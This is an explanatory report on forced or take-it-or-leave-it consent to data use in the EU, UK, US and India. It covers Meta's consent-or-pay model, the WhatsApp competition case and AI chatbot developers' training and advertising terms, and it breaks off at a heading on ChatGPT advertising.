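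The Court held that a company can rely on a contract to justify data use only if it shows that the use is "objectively indispensable" to something essential in the contract. The judges doubted that personalisation met this standard, because Facebook could offer an equivalent service without it. They also rejected legitimate interests as a legal basis for personalised advertising. They wrote that users cannot reasonably expect the company to use their data for this purpose without their consent, even if the service is free.

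That left consent, which the Court held a dominant company can validly obtain, though its dominance matters because users may have no real choice. Users must be able to refuse individual uses of data that aren't necessary for the contract without giving up the whole network. The company therefore has to offer them an equivalent alternative without that data use, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

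Barczentewicz thinks people often read too much into the judgment. The German order was about data from other services and websites, so in his view the Court did not require consent for advertising based only on what people do on Facebook itself. The facts of the case support his reading, but the Court's sentence about what users can reasonably expect is not limited to data from other services and websites. The European authorities have read it broadly, and Meta chose to ask for consent.

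### Paying to refuse

Meta adopted a consent-or-pay model in November 2023. According to Fortune (2024), the ad-free subscription cost at least €10 a month. Meta presented it as the kind of paid alternative the Court had described.

Someone who objected to tracking but not to advertising had to pay for a subscription that removed both.

The European Data Protection Board responded in April 2024 with Opinion 08/2024, which the Dutch, Norwegian and Hamburg authorities had requested. It concluded that in most cases large online platforms cannot obtain valid consent if they offer people only a choice between accepting personalised advertising and paying a fee. The Board recommended that platforms consider also offering a free version with advertising that uses little or no personal data. It did not prohibit fees, but said that a company has to assess in each case whether its fee leaves people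 with a genuine choice.

The Board's reasoning about detriment depends partly on how much people lose by leaving a platform. The opinion applies to large platforms, where these losses are likely to be greatest.

It leaves smaller companies, including newspapers, under the general test, but they can fail that too. In August 2025 Austria's Federal Administrative Court ruled against the consent-or-pay wall of the newspaper *Der Standard*. Readers who didn't pay had to accept all uses of their data at once, so their consent was not specific. A website that asked about each use separately would have avoided this objection and could still have charged a fee.

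Meta tried to have the opinion annulled. Newman (2025) reports in *Meta appeals to EU top court* that a lower EU court rejected the case as inadmissible and that Meta appealed.

### The Commission's decision of April 2025

From March 2024 Meta also had to comply with the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large platforms that businesses depend on to reach their customers. Article 5(2) prohibits gatekeepers from combining a person's data across services unless the person has had a specific choice and has given consent that meets the GDPR's standard. People who refuse must get a version that is less personalised but otherwise equivalent.

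The rule covers Meta's advertising because EU law treats the company's advertising service as separate from its social networks. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that the case was about combining data from the advertising service with data from Facebook, Instagram and Meta's other services. Choosing an advertisement based on someone's Facebook activity can therefore count as combining data, even if none of the data came from another company.

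On 23 April 2025 the European Commission, which enforces the DMA, found that Meta's subscription model had broken the law. According to the Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), Meta had not given users the specific choice of an equivalent service that used less of their data, and had not let them consent freely. The Commission fined Meta €200 million. Barczentewicz calculated that the maximum fine would have been €15.2 billion.

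The decision covered only the period from March to November 2024, because Meta then changed its offer. Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, notes that the Commission gave Meta 60 days to comply and was still assessing the newer offer. If a gatekeeper doesn't comply, the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments of up to 5 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover.

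The Commission's reasoning about the fee is stricter than the Board's. The DMA allows the less personalised version to be worse if that results directly from having less data, but the Commission treated a fee as a condition of access. As Barczentewicz puts it, if Meta offers a free service to anyone in the EU, it cannot charge people for the version that doesn't combine their data. On this reading, the size of the fee doesn't matter.

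The Commission's reasoning also addresses part of Meta's complaint, because it leaves Meta free to charge a fee as long as it doesn't charge only the people who refuse consent. Lamb (2025), a Meta vice president, writes in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* that nobody expects telecoms companies or newspapers to work for free, and that Meta deserves fair payment. Meta could charge everyone the same fee, though it would probably lose many users, possibly to rivals.

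Lamb also objects that Meta is now the only company in Europe that can't offer a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised advertising. The DMA deliberately applies only to gatekeepers, of which there were seven at the end of 2025. Other gatekeepers have also had to ask for consent. The Commission reports that a "significant percentage" of people refused to let Microsoft and Alphabet (Google's parent company) combine their data, but it gives no figure.

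### The argument about the fee

Lamb's main legal argument is that the authorities have ignored the Court of Justice. He says the judges declared in July 2023 that a dominant company can obtain valid consent by offering a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised advertising, and that they "specifically assessed our ads business model".

The Court had not assessed Meta's subscription, which launched four months after the judgment. It said in general terms that a company would have to offer an equivalent alternative and that any fee must be appropriate. It didn't explain how to calculate an appropriate fee or assess an actual price. The judgment therefore doesn't show that about €10 a month for a version without advertisements would have met these requirements.

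Still, Lamb is right that the Court expected some dominant companies to charge. The Court was writing about Facebook and could easily have required a free alternative. If large platforms can hardly ever satisfy the GDPR by offering a paid alternative, as the Board's opinion suggests, the Court's reference to a fee has very little effect in the kind of case it was deciding.

The Board gives weight to the words "if necessary", which suggest that a company should consider a free alternative first. That reading depends partly on the translation. The case came from Germany, so the German text is the authentic one, and its word, *gegebenenfalls*, can also mean "where applicable". If that is the meaning, the Court was only noting that the alternative might have a price. The English wording favours the Board, but it is weak support for a rule that affects hundreds of millions of people.

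The Board's other argument, that a fee can leave people without a genuine choice, is stronger because it comes from the GDPR itself. Nearly everyone accepts tracking when refusing it costs money. This doesn't prove that a fee is inappropriate, but it is hard to treat as a sign of free consent.

The judgment matters less to the DMA decision than Lamb suggests. The judges were interpreting the GDPR, but the obligation to offer a specific choice comes from the DMA, which did not yet apply to Meta. A court could decide that the Commission misread the GDPR and still uphold its finding that Meta failed to offer an equivalent, less personalised service. A win for Meta on the fee would help other companies that use consent-or-pay, but it might not save Meta's own model.

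### The screens of January 2026

Meta introduced a free option with "less personalised ads" in November 2024. It did not require people to choose between this option and full personalisation, and many probably never saw it. People who chose advertisements over a subscription saw a screen with the words "all set" before the choice between less and full personalisation.

In December 2025 Meta agreed to present the options differently. The European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first time Meta's networks would offer such a choice, although Meta had already offered the less personalised option for a year. The Commission evidently did not regard the earlier version as an effective choice.

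Since January 2026, people have first chosen between subscribing and using the service "free of charge with ads". Those who choose ads tap "Agree" on another screen and must then pick one of two kinds of ads. According to Meta (2026), people would no longer be able to dismiss this choice from March, and those who had chosen ads would receive reminders, including one in January 2027 that they could not dismiss.

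| Option | Monthly price | Advertisements | Data Meta uses to choose them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised ads | Free | Yes | Activity on Facebook and Instagram, plus data from other companies if the user's settings allow it |
| Less personalised ads | Free | Yes, with breaks that interrupt browsing | Age, gender, location, device, the content on screen and responses to advertisements |
| Subscription | €5.99 on the web or €7.99 in the phone apps, plus €4 or €5 for a second Facebook or Instagram account | No | None |

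To get the reduced price for a second account, people have to add both accounts to the same "Accounts Center", which is also how they agree to let Meta combine data between Facebook and Instagram for purposes such as posting to both at once. Someone who wanted to keep the accounts separate would apparently have to pay €5.99 a month for each on the web, a total of €11.98 instead of €9.99.

The consumer federation BEUC accepts that Meta has made some improvements, including removing the "all set" screen. But BEUC's *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026) argues that the new version still breaks the law. It objects to the order and wording of the screens and to the quality of the less personalised service.

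People see the less personalised option only after they have turned down the subscription. Someone may therefore pay to avoid tracking without learning that they could have reduced it for free. In an open letter, Check My Ads (2026) asks Meta to put all three options on the first screen. This seems reasonable, since it would take almost no design work and would let people compare their options.

BEUC also thinks Meta probably still preselects personalised advertising for people who had it before. This may be the most serious objection to the design, because pre-ticked boxes strongly affect what people accept. Barczentewicz, who is generally critical of the Commission, says that preselection was the only feature of the 2024 version that the Commission questioned in its decision, and that Meta could easily remove it.

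Some of BEUC's complaints about wording are weaker. It objects that the sentence "Your ads will be less related to your interests" makes the option sound unpleasant, but the sentence is true and people need that information to make an informed choice. BEUC has a better case when it points out that the screens describe the benefits of personalised advertising without explaining how Meta tracks people to provide it. The Court of Justice held in a 2020 case about a Romanian telecoms company that people must be able to understand easily the consequences of consenting.

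The dispute over ad breaks is harder to settle. BEUC argues that having less data doesn't force Meta to interrupt people's browsing, so the breaks are not a "direct consequence" of refusal and the DMA doesn't allow them. Barczentewicz thinks the Commission may have left room to accept them. Meta could argue that it needs the breaks because less personalised ads earn less. BEUC's reading fits the text better, because lost income is at most an indirect consequence of lacking the data, and the Commission has already refused to let Meta recover that income through a fee.

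Meta's compliance report, published eleven days before BEUC's analysis, defends the same screens. Meta describes the choice as neutral and compares it to a dimmer switch that lets people turn down the relevance of their advertisements. It maintains that the free option goes "far above and beyond" what the DMA requires. Meta also says that the only difference between the services is whether people receive personalised advertising. The screens that BEUC recorded contradict this, since they warn people who choose the less personalised option about ad breaks and limits on their ability to advertise and earn money from advertisements.

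Lamb adds that the less personalised option uses almost 90 percent less data and makes the service worse. He reports that people close advertisements as irrelevant or repetitive almost 800 percent more often, and that advertisers get 70 percent fewer sales or other responses on Meta's own services. He doesn't give the starting rate for closed advertisements, so they could still be rare after the increase. The loss of responses may well be real, but it also gives Meta a strong reason to steer people towards full personalisation.

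### Functions that still depend on agreement

Meta's compliance report also describes services that people lose, in whole or in part, if they don't let the company combine their data. People who refuse cannot use Facebook Dating at all. Meta says it promises Dating users that they will not see their Facebook friends there, and that it can't keep this promise without data from Facebook. This is a good reason to use a list of someone's friends, but not the rest of their Facebook data.

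People who refuse to connect Facebook's games with their account can play only single-player games. Those who refuse to connect Messenger have to open a new Messenger account without their old conversations, though they can still read these through Facebook's own chat function. After discussions with the Commission, Meta added a tool that copies their contacts to the new account once.

In these milder forms of forced consent, much depends on which data a function needs. A game needs a list of a user's Facebook friends to let them play together, but that doesn't require a company to ask for all of the user's data. Meta could request only the friends list, and the tool for copying contacts suggests that Meta can separate this information from the rest.

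### Where the European case stands

Meta filed its challenge to the €200 million fine on 4 July 2025. MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025) reports that the company accuses the Commission of misinterpreting the earlier judgment, disregarding the views of data protection authorities and refusing access to information. The Commission's report of May 2026 describes the case as still pending and does not mention any penalty payments. No ruling or penalty appears to have followed by early December 2026.

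The EU's General Court ruled partly in Meta's favour on 3 June 2026, in a separate case that did not concern the fine or the advertising model. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), it annulled the decision that had made Facebook Marketplace subject to the DMA and upheld the one covering Messenger.

The Commission has not approved the new screens either. It said it would collect evidence on their effects and on how many people choose each option. These figures would show how people respond when a major social network makes them choose between two free versions. BEUC wants the Commission to impose penalty payments if Meta doesn't comply, and has asked data protection authorities to complete their own investigations, since a decision under the DMA doesn't settle whether Meta complies with the GDPR.

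### Consent-or-pay in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's definition of consent and Article 7(4) after leaving the EU, but its regulator has been more willing to accept fees. In guidance published in January 2025, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that consent-or-pay can be lawful if a company can show that people choose freely. It told companies to consider the balance of power between them and their users, whether the fee is appropriate, whether people who pay get an equivalent service, and whether the design explains the choice fairly.

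These factors are close to the Board's, and the ICO also recognises that existing users of an important service may find it hard to leave. The main difference is that the Board expects large platforms with only a paid alternative to fail to obtain valid consent in most cases, while the ICO leaves the company to show that its particular offer is fair.

British law also lets people object to direct marketing without giving a reason. Tanya O'Carroll, a human rights campaigner, sued Meta using this right, and the ICO supported her view that personalised advertising on Facebook counts as direct marketing. Meta settled in March 2025 and agreed to stop using her data for such advertising. Her claim didn't depend on whether she had consented, so Meta could not answer it by improving its consent screen.

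In September 2025 Meta announced an ad-free subscription for British users at £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 in the phone apps. The ICO welcomed it, noting that Meta had substantially lowered the price it first proposed. Meta did not add a free option with less personalised advertising like the one in the EU. British users pay less than EU users to avoid advertisements, but those who can't afford a subscription have a weaker way to refuse personalised advertising.

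## How do the United States and India treat take-it-or-leave-it terms?

European law includes a test of whether people could refuse a data use without suffering for it. The United States has no general federal privacy law with such a test, and India's data protection act doesn't fully apply until 2027. Authorities in both countries have mostly relied on older laws about contracts, misleading business practices and the abuse of market power.

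### When a click binds an American user

American courts usually enforce online terms if the website gave reasonably prominent notice of them and the user did something that clearly showed agreement. Courts normally enforce clickwrap, in which the user ticks a box or presses a button marked "I agree". Browsewrap, which treats people as having agreed just because they used the website, is normally unenforceable unless they actually knew about the terms. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to hold people to the terms of a free Netscape program because they could see them only by scrolling past the download button.

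Many companies use something in between, such as a line of small print near a "Continue" button. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), a woman who had signed up for a trial of gym classes sued over renewed charges, and the company tried to send her to private arbitration under its terms. A federal appeals court in California decided by two to one that she had never accepted them. One screen said that people agreed by "signing up", but its button was labelled "Continue", so she could not tell which action counted as agreement. The dissenting judge warned that the decision would push websites towards clickwrap. That would give companies better proof of agreement without making users any freer to refuse.

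Courts rarely ask whether the user had an alternative, because under contract law they judge agreement mainly by what people do. Someone who signs reluctantly or without reading is normally bound. A practical reason is that if a contract depended on each customer's other options, the same click would bind a person with three suitable apps but not a neighbour whose friends all used one.

Duress and unconscionability are more relevant exceptions. Duress normally requires a wrongful threat, and a company that withholds a service it has no duty to provide usually isn't making one. Unconscionability lets a court reject grossly unfair terms, but most states require both an unfair bargaining process and an unfair result. A contract of adhesion helps to show an unfair process. It is harder to convince a judge that a data policy is grossly unfair when millions of people accept it in exchange for a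 free service.

A company sued for invasion of privacy can also use its data policy as a defence, arguing that the user consented. In *Calhoun v. Google* (2024), people who had used the Chrome browser without linking it to their Google accounts sued over data collection, and Google pointed to its general privacy policy. The appeals court sent the case back because the lower court had not properly asked whether a reasonable user would have understood the policy to permit the collection, given what Chrome's own privacy notice said. This test protects people from confusing policies, but a clear policy that they could not refuse would probably pass it.

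### Deception and unfairness

The FTC can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh that injury.

The FTC's unfairness test could apply to forced consent, because someone who can't refuse a data use can't avoid the harm it causes. But the FTC must first show a substantial injury, and losing a choice may not count as one.

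In February 2024, FTC staff warned companies against quietly changing their terms to allow new uses of customers' data, such as training AI. They wrote that a company could be acting unfairly or deceptively if it collected data under one set of promises and then loosened those promises retroactively, disclosing the change only through an unannounced edit. The warning drew on earlier cases. In 2004 the FTC settled with the maker of Hooked on Phonics, a reading course. The company had promised not to share customers' information, rented it to marketers anyway and then rewrote its policy. Under the settlement, it gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals.

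The warning concerns secret changes, so it offers little to users when a company openly announces a change and tells them to accept it or leave. The warning was also a staff blog post, which doesn't bind anyone.

### Televisions and cars

The FTC's 2017 case against the television maker Vizio involved paying customers. According to the complaint, which New Jersey joined, software on 11 million televisions recognised what was on the screen second by second, whether it came from cable, a DVD or a streaming device. Vizio sold the viewing histories to other companies, which could add details such as a household's income and marital status. It had also installed the software remotely on sets people already owned.

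Vizio collected viewing data by default through a setting called "Smart Interactivity", whose description mentioned programme offers and suggestions but not the sale of viewing histories. Vizio paid $2.2 million, deleted most of the older data and agreed to get people's express consent through a notice separate from its privacy policy. The order did not forbid Vizio from making functions depend on that consent. Maureen Ohlhausen, the FTC's acting chair, supported the settlement but questioned whether collecting viewing data caused the "substantial injury" required to find a practice unfair.

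The harm was easier to show in the case against General Motors and its OnStar service. The FTC alleged that GM recorded drivers' precise locations, as often as every three seconds, along with events such as hard braking and late-night driving. GM sold the data to consumer reporting agencies, and insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. Drivers had enrolled through Smart Driver, a feature GM promoted as a way to improve their driving. The FTC called the enrolment process misleading and said some drivers didn't know they had joined.

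The FTC proposed an order against GM in January 2025 and made it final a year later. For five years, GM may not give location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies. For twenty years, it must generally get express consent before collecting, using or sharing data from its cars, and must let owners turn off the collection of precise location data where the vehicle allows it. The option to turn off collection does more to address forced consent than the consent requirement does, because it lets people refuse and still drive the car.

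In December 2025 Texas sued Samsung, Sony, LG, Hisense and TCL under its law against deceptive trade practices. The state alleged that their televisions could capture what was on the screen every half second, and owners could turn this on with one press during setup but had to search through several menus to turn it off. A court temporarily ordered Hisense to stop collecting such data from Texans. Samsung settled in February 2026 and agreed to ask for express consent.

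In all these cases the authorities complained mainly that people didn't know what they had accepted. A television maker could resolve most of that complaint by showing a screen that openly asks for viewing data, even if it blocked streaming for anyone who refused.

### California's price for refusing

California's main privacy law comes closest to addressing take-it-or-leave-it terms directly. It lets people tell larger businesses not to sell their data or share it for advertising based on their activity across different companies' services. A business may not deny people a product, charge them more or give them worse service for using these rights.

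As an exception, California lets a business charge a different price or offer a different quality of service if the difference is reasonably related to what the person's data are worth to the business. The state therefore permits consent-or-pay but limits the price. Its regulations give the example of a music service with a free version and a $5 monthly subscription. If only subscribers can stop the company from selling their data, the company is discriminating unlawfully unless the $5 is reasonably related to the value of the data.

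The limit is looser than it sounds because the business estimates the data's value itself and can choose among several methods. One method uses the revenue or profit the business gets from the data, which can be much more than it would lose if the person refused tracking.

The rule also protects people only when they use a right the law gives them. Californians have no general right to stop a company from using data from its own service to choose advertisements, so a social network can still require members to accept this. State laws are changing. California is requiring browsers to offer an opt-out signal, and Maryland is limiting what data companies may collect.

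### WhatsApp's deadline in India

Indian courts first treated WhatsApp's data policy as a matter of contract. Facebook, now Meta, bought the messaging app in 2014. In August 2016, WhatsApp announced that it would share account information with Facebook. Existing users had 30 days to opt out of having that information used for advertising and product improvement, but people who joined later could not opt out. *Meta Platforms Inc vs Competition Commission Of India & Ors* (Bhushan, 2025), the judgment of the tribunal that hears competition appeals, recounts how the Delhi High Court rejected a challenge to the policy. The court held that users had entered a private contract voluntarily and that those who objected could "opt for deletion of their account".

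In January 2021 WhatsApp told its users in India to accept a new policy by 8 February, after which they would "need to accept these updates to continue using WhatsApp". The company later moved the deadline to 15 May. On 7 May it announced that nobody would lose their account or any functions for refusing, although people still had to accept the policy to message businesses.

The Competition Commission of India had opened an inquiry by then. In its order, *Updated Terms of Service and Privacy Policy for WhatsApp users* (2024), the Commission found that Meta had abused a dominant position through WhatsApp. Indian law forbids a dominant company from imposing an unfair condition on its customers, so the Commission had to establish that Meta was dominant, that it had imposed a condition, and that the condition was unfair.

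To establish dominance, the Commission relied on network effects and on WhatsApp's size. WhatsApp had 534 million monthly users in India, compared with Telegram's 86 million. WhatsApp argued that switching was easy because rival apps were mostly free. The Commission answered that losing contact with people, rather than price, made switching hard.

India's Competition Commission found that WhatsApp had imposed the condition because users had to accept the data sharing or give up the app. WhatsApp pointed out that other digital services also offer no opt-out, but the Commission held that dominant companies have a special responsibility and can't justify their terms by industry norms. It found the condition unfair because it was one-sided and let WhatsApp share data for purposes beyond messaging, which users could not reasonably expect. It treated privacy as part of a service's quality, so weakening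 privacy makes the product worse and is comparable to raising its price.

### Did the deadline make people accept?

WhatsApp and the Commission drew opposite conclusions from users' acceptance of the update. According to WhatsApp, about 43 percent of registered users who had joined before the update accepted it before the company withdrew the threat on 7 May 2021, and another 41 percent accepted between then and March 2023. WhatsApp argued that more would have accepted before the withdrawal if the deadline had coerced them. It also noted that the Commission never asked any users why they accepted.

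The Commission preferred to count daily users, because registered accounts include fake and abandoned ones. It calculated that the 264.5 million people who had accepted by then equaled 61 percent of daily users. This figure is doubtful too, since some people who accepted may not have used the app every day.

Neither percentage shows whether people accepted under pressure. WhatsApp withdrew the threat eight days before the deadline, so people who had not yet accepted might still have been planning to. Acceptance after the announcement doesn't prove that people were content either, because the Commission found that WhatsApp still offered only an "Accept" button on later screens and did not tell people that refusing was now safe. The best evidence of pressure is the notice itself, in which WhatsApp told people they would lose the app.

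WhatsApp has a stronger argument about what the update changed. It said the 2016 policy already allowed the sharing and the new one only explained it better. The Commission compared the texts and found that the new one described the data much more broadly. It also complained that WhatsApp had removed an opt-out, but that choice had lasted only 30 days and had never been open to new users. WhatsApp said it still honoured the choices people made in 2016. The Commission doubted this because the new policy contained no such promise.

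WhatsApp added that it could not read personal messages and did not share people's contact lists. According to Newslaundry's *Meta ‘disagrees’ with CCI fine of Rs 213 crore* (2024), Meta maintained that the update "was offered as a choice for users at the time". This claim is hard to reconcile with the wording of the January notice.

### From the fine to the Supreme Court

The Commission fined Meta 2.13 billion rupees, about $25 million. It started with the average yearly Indian turnover of WhatsApp and of Meta's display advertising, took 4 percent and then reduced the result by 60 percent, partly because WhatsApp had withdrawn its threat:

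133.2 billion × 0.04 × 0.40 ≈ 2.13 billion rupees

More important for users, India's competition regulator banned WhatsApp for five years from sharing their data with other Meta companies for advertising. If WhatsApp shared data for other purposes unrelated to running the app, it had to explain which data it shared and why, let all users opt out, and stop making the sharing a condition of using the app.

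The companies appealed, arguing that updating standard terms can't be an abuse in itself, and that forbidding a large company to do what its smaller rivals do punishes it for being large. This would be a good objection to a ban on standard terms, but the Commission's order still let WhatsApp insist on any data use that its service needed.

On 4 November 2025 the tribunal upheld the fine and the finding of an unfair condition but cancelled the five-year ban. It agreed that people had no real alternatives, so their acceptance was involuntary. It also upheld a finding that the data sharing shut rivals out of the advertising market, though it rejected a charge that Meta had used its dominance in messaging to protect its advertising business.

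After the cancellation, the surviving instructions about user choice covered purposes "other than advertising", so the most profitable use of the data seemed to be exempt. The Commission asked for a clarification, and in December the tribunal extended the instructions to advertising and gave WhatsApp three months to comply. Rediff's *WhatsApp Data Sharing* quotes the tribunal's reasoning that people's rights are protected once they can "opt in or opt out of data sharing" at any stage.

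The companies then appealed to the Supreme Court, as did the Commission. At a hearing on 3 February 2026, reported in Supreme Court Observer's *SC comes down heavily on WhatsApp and Meta*, the judges called the policy "a decent way of committing theft of private information". Chief Justice Surya Kant asked whether a household's domestic help could understand it. When the companies said the service was free, he replied that they had made people addicted to it. Verdictum reports that the court compared the agreement to one between a lion and a lamb.

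These remarks resemble Zuboff's view of consent, but the judges made them at a hearing, not in a ruling. On 23 February WhatsApp promised to carry out the tribunal's instructions, and the court let the companies withdraw their requests for temporary relief, according to The Hitavada's *Will comply with CCI directions on data sharing, WhatsApp tells SC* (2026). The court does not appear to have decided the appeals since. The older case about the 2016 policy, before the court since 2017, was also pending in February.

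If WhatsApp keeps its promise, Indian users can refuse the additional sharing and still use the app. No American case in this section secured that choice for users of a free service. But the Commission asked only for an opt-out, so people who ignore the notification may go on sharing their data, and the research on cookie notices suggests that many will.

### India's data protection act

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 goes further on paper. It requires consent to be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and limits that consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. People can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, though they bear the consequences of withdrawing. The act allows some uses without consent, including certain government functions and some uses of data that people provided voluntarily.

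The act gives the example of a woman who installs an app for consulting doctors. The app asks to use her data for the consultation and also to read her phone's contact list, and she agrees to both. Because the consultation doesn't require the contacts, her consent doesn't cover them. She does not have to show that she misunderstood the request or had no other app to use.

A company might try to avoid this by naming advertising as a separate purpose, for which browsing data are necessary. The word "unconditional" in India's definition of consent seems to block that if the company refuses service to people who say no, but no Indian court has yet decided how strictly to read it. The GDPR's definition does not include that word, and the regulation only requires authorities to take such conditions into account.

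The main provisions of India's data protection act take effect in 2027. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court is considering a request to suspend parts of the act in a case about press freedom. The competition case will still matter then. *Analysis of NCLAT’s judgement in WhatsApp v Competition Commission of India*, by the Indian digital rights group SFLC.in, reports that the tribunal said complying with the act is separate from complying with the competition remedies.

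### Which laws ask whether people could refuse?

| Law | What an authority has to decide | Does it matter whether people could refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| American contract law | Whether the user had notice and showed agreement | Rarely, and only alongside grossly unfair terms |
| FTC: deception | Whether the company misled people | No |
| FTC: unfairness | Whether people suffered substantial harm they could not reasonably avoid | Yes, if there is enough harm |
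| California's privacy law | Whether the company penalised someone for using a privacy right | The law itself lets people refuse some uses |
| Indian competition law | Whether a dominant company imposed an unfair condition | Yes |
| India's data protection act | Whether consent was free and unconditional | Apparently, but courts have not tested it |

The lack of alternatives gets its most thorough examination under competition law, as in the German case against Facebook. But competition law is slow and covers few companies. WhatsApp's users waited almost four years for the Competition Commission of India's order, and a messaging app with a small market share could have set the same condition lawfully.

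A speaker maker that openly tells owners to accept a new data policy or lose updates would escape most of these laws, because it has deceived nobody and probably isn't dominant. The FTC could call the condition unfair, since people who have already paid can't easily avoid it, but the agency would have to persuade a court that losing updates or giving up listening data is a substantial injury.

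## What do users of AI services agree to?

The terms people accept to use an AI chatbot usually let the company train later models on their conversations, and some companies now use the conversations to choose advertisements. People can often opt out of these uses and keep the service. But many of the settings are on by default, and opting out does not remove what a model has already learned.

### Six developers in 2025

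King and colleagues studied the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates accounted for nearly 90 percent of the American chatbot market. They collected 28 documents by taking each company's main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025, following its links, and opening an account with each chatbot to see what a new user would be shown. They labelled the relevant passages by hand, mostly with categories from California's privacy law, and a second person checked each set of labels. They did not use AI for the labelling because they doubted it would be accurate enough.

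This method shows what companies disclose, which may differ from what they do. Companies often wrote that they "may" train on chats, and King and colleagues assumed that a company did so unless it ruled this out.

| Developer | Training on chats by default | How long it kept chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Apparently | Some indefinitely | Unclear |
| Anthropic | From September 2025 | 30 days, or five years if the user allowed training | No accounts |
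| Google | Yes | 18 months, or three years for chats its reviewers had read | Trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in |
| Meta | Yes | No clear limit | Probably trained on teenagers' chats |
| Microsoft | Yes | For a limited time | Did not train on chats from signed-in minors |
| OpenAI | Yes | Some indefinitely | Probably trained on teenagers' chats |

Amazon is the least certain case because its written policies did not mention AI training. King and colleagues relied instead on a notice in its Nova chatbot about using people's interactions to develop AI models. Their evidence about teenagers is also indirect for Meta and OpenAI, which accepted users from age thirteen and did not mention treating teenagers' chats differently.

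Some companies also trained their chatbots on data from their other products, which could include data from people who had never used the chatbot. Microsoft listed its search engine Bing, its news site MSN and people's interactions with advertisements as sources. Meta included posts, photos and captions from its social networks, but not private messages.

Researchers had to work hard to find all this out. OpenAI alone relied on at least six documents, and nearly every company described some practices only in secondary policies or help pages. According to King and colleagues, most companies email customers about substantial changes to the main policy but not about changes to these other documents.

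OpenAI labelled its training setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues consider this an attempt to make people feel guilty for refusing. The wording encourages acceptance, but it also gives the actual reason for the request. OpenAI also turned the setting on by default, which is a more serious problem because most people never change a default.

### What paying changes

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published newer terms. The main differences are between personal and business accounts.

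| Account | Training on chats | Advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes |
| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | No |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise and Edu | No, unless the organisation opts in | No |
| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Depends on a choice the user makes | No |
| Claude for Work, Government and Education | Separate commercial terms | No |

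A personal subscription to either chatbot therefore buys no extra protection from training, which doesn't fit the common idea that people give up their data because they don't pay. Organisations get the better default, probably because their lawyers would not let staff use a product that trained on confidential documents. Individual customers don't have that bargaining power.

Opting out also does not cover every conversation. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (2026), it applies only to new ones. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes two exceptions to a user's opt-out. Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train the models that detect misuse. If a user rates an answer with the thumbs up or down button, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it after separating it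 from the user's account details.

Anthropic and OpenAI both let people keep a single conversation out of training, Anthropic with "incognito" chats and OpenAI with temporary ones. OpenAI may keep a copy of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety purposes. These options are useful for someone who doesn't mind training in general but wants to ask about a divorce, though they have to remember to choose one before they start.

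OpenAI also tells people not to enter sensitive information they would not want anyone to review or use. This advice is hard to follow for a person who wants help with a medical test result.

### Anthropic's deadline

Until September 2025, Anthropic trained its Claude models on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, with exceptions such as safety reviews. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), published on 28 August, gave existing users until 8 October to accept the updated terms and decide whether to allow training on their chats. After that, they could not continue using Claude until they had chosen.

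The choice appeared in a pop-up window that, according to an article on techyes, had a large black "Accept" button and, below it in smaller print, an already enabled switch for training. Anyone who pressed the button without noticing the switch allowed Anthropic to use their chats. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) therefore describes the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Anthropic said the change gave users a choice, although they had been able to choose before.

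Users who turned off training kept every function, and Anthropic continued to delete their chats after 30 days instead of keeping them for five years. The new rules applied only to new chats and old ones that users resumed. This was not forced consent to training in the strict sense, because users lost access only if they refused to answer or rejected the updated terms as a whole.

The deadline was arguably fairer than a quiet change of default, because everyone who kept using Claude had to see the question. But the switch was already on, like a pre-ticked box on a cookie notice, which undid much of that advantage. Anthropic could have shown two equal buttons, as Check My Ads has asked Meta to do with its advertising options. Because it didn't, the number of people who left the switch on is poor evidence of how many wanted to help.

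### Meta's notice

Meta announced on 1 October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with its assistant, Meta AI, to choose the posts and advertisements they see. In Meta's example, someone who chats about hiking might then see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails or advertisements for boots. The company began notifying people by email and in its apps in early October, and the change took effect on 16 December.

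The notice did not ask users for a response. They could adjust their general advertising preferences, but the only way to refuse this use of their chats was to stop using Meta AI, which Meta has built into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They could still use the apps, so this was a milder form of forced consent than the deadline WhatsApp set for its Indian users in 2021.

Meta promised not to choose advertisements based on conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership. That removes some of the most dangerous uses. But the promise does not cover a conversation about running out of money before payday, which would greatly interest a lender.

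At first the change did not apply in the European Union, the United Kingdom or South Korea. Meta ran the assistant there without using chats for advertising, so the product evidently did not depend on that use. Its American users were in a weaker position because of American law.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

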